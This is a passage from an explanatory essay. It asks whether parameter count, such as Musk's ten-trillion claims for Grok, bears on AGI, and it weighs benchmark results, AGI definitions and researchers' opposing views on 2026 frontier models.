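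Musk did not argue in any of these remarks that a certain number of parameters would produce AGI. He gave the 10% estimate before he announced the six-trillion figure, and repeated it unchanged in that announcement. He also claimed that Grok had more intelligence per gigabyte than its competitors, which is a claim about how well a model uses its size. In 2026 he emphasised other reasons for optimism. He told investors in August that 25 years of SpaceX's data would go into training Grok 5, and in December he said that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models.

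凤凰网's article about Bel argues that because GPT-4, with about a trillion parameters, had roughly an undergraduate's common sense, ten trillion should bring a qualitative change. It likens the result to combining the brain capacity of all the world's top experts. But if one parameter counts as one synapse, the model would have at most a tenth of one expert's capacity. By comparing the model with GPT-4, the article also attributes to size the gains from everything else developers have improved since 2023.

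### Whether frontier models now qualify as AGI

The strongest evidence that they do comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

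Frontier models also do long practical work, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5, during early testing, changed a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In biology, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled people at operating protein-design software, and found strong drug candidates for nine of its 14 targets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the November models wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices.

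These achievements would have satisfied many people's idea of AGI a few years ago. In September 2025 Himanshu Tyagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science, told TechRadar that Grok 5 would probably be so good at online research that "You can call that AGI". He doubted that it would soon solve new scientific problems, but other models have since done so.

They are less reliable at producing work that an expert would accept without changes. FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, grades changes to software by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. On an earlier version of the test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 13.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, though scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Fable 5.2's score may not be below human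 level, since maintainers also reject many human contributions, but someone who gives such work to the best available model still has to check it.

The ability-profile definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a more systematic answer. GPT-5's total of 57% was up from 27% for GPT-4. Out of ten points in each domain, the two models had:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
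| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, because the definition requires only the level of a well-educated adult. Even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise a model's score. The 2026 models have probably improved in domains where GPT-5 was weak. For instance, Fable 5 completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. But a model that can't store lasting memories would still score at most 90%, below the 100% that the definition requires.

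Saved notes partly make up for this. When Anthropic tested its models on the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to saved files helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds that can hide a missing ability, so they would not award points for them. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a model together with its tools and might give more credit, but their ten faculties include learning, and a system would have to match the median adult in all ten.

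There is some evidence that models are getting better at learning within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent learns to act in unfamiliar environments, and Claude Opus 5 easily led it at launch, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and still not remember them the next day unless it writes them down. An employee who had to rely on notes for everything learned since being hired would find many jobs difficult.

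OpenAI's definition requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so whether the models meet it depends heavily on whether physical work counts. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics tests with the 5.2 models, but that is far from being able to repair plumbing or care for a patient. Molla wrote in early 2026 that neither Tesla's self-driving software nor its Optimus robot showed anything resembling general intelligence. If the definition covers only work done on a computer, the case that the models meet it is much stronger. Models now outperform most people at many such tasks, but a job usually also involves remembering clients, noticing what needs doing without being asked, and taking responsibility for the result.

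### Researchers who disagree about AGI

Some researchers think AGI arrived some time ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, including ones their developers had not planned for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 that was slow and awkward but already general-purpose. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar case in *Nature*, arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person meets that standard.

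Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took the opposite view in September 2025. He called it nonsense to describe the models of the time as having PhD-level intelligence, because they could do some things at that level but still made simple mistakes and couldn't learn continually. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a "world model", an internal understanding of how physical things behave and what causes what. Farrell and Shalizi, who see language models as a cultural technology, reject the idea that these models are developing into minds.

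Much of this disagreement is about whether one serious gap should disqualify a system. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could afterwards form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still had an above-average IQ, held conversations and solved crossword puzzles, and few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. This supports Chen and colleagues. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which is a reason for a definition based on work to treat lasting memory as essential.

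LeCun's objection is easier to test, and the results since 2025 have weakened it. A model that plays a video game from the images on screen, or designs a working electronic device, must represent much about how things behave. The objection still has force for robots, which have to act quickly in places that no text describes in enough detail.

None of these people use parameter count as a test of AGI. If the generous view is right, models reached AGI well before ten trillion parameters, since GPT-4 probably had one to two trillion. On the strict view, the most important ability models lack is lasting learning, which adding parameters doesn't provide if they stay fixed during use.

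### Why these models don't show what size does

If Mythos 5 does have about ten trillion parameters, its abilities are consistent with the careful version of the claim, which is about a model of that size with the best current training. But Anthropic changed much more than the size. Its recent models also learned from newer data, had more reinforcement learning, and can use tools and think for a long time before answering. Anthropic hasn't published results for a smaller model with the same advantages.

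Among released models, the one that seems larger isn't always better. Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that Mythos Preview scored 43% on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics, while Mythos 5 scored 55%, although Mythos 5 costs less than half as much to use. If price even roughly reflects size, better training more than made up for having fewer parameters in both cases. But Opus 4.8, cheaper than either Mythos model, scored only 34%, which fits the view that larger models are better when their training is similarly good.

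Safeguards also complicate the comparison. When they detect a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so a test of the public model can partly measure Opus 4.8.

Li's data on open models come closer to isolating the effect of size, because the models' sizes are public and their release dates span more than two years. Li fitted each test's scores to both size and date. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month, while recall of obscure facts hardly improved. The critics who rejected Li's size estimates tested the finding about recall in several ways, and it held each time.

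A new model can reason far better than an older one of the same size, but it won't know many more obscure facts. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores on Li's factual test, compared with 52% on GPQA Diamond. These percentages overstate the effect of size itself, because developers usually train larger models with more compute. The largest model in the data had only 1.6 trillion parameters, so the pattern might change before ten trillion.

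xAI could provide a better test. Its list from April 2026 included language models with 1, 1.5, 6 and 10 trillion parameters, all in training at the same data centre. If the company gave them the same data and the same later training and then published all their scores, people could see how much the largest gained from its size. They would also need the active parameter counts, since a larger model that does more calculation per token has two advantages over a smaller one.
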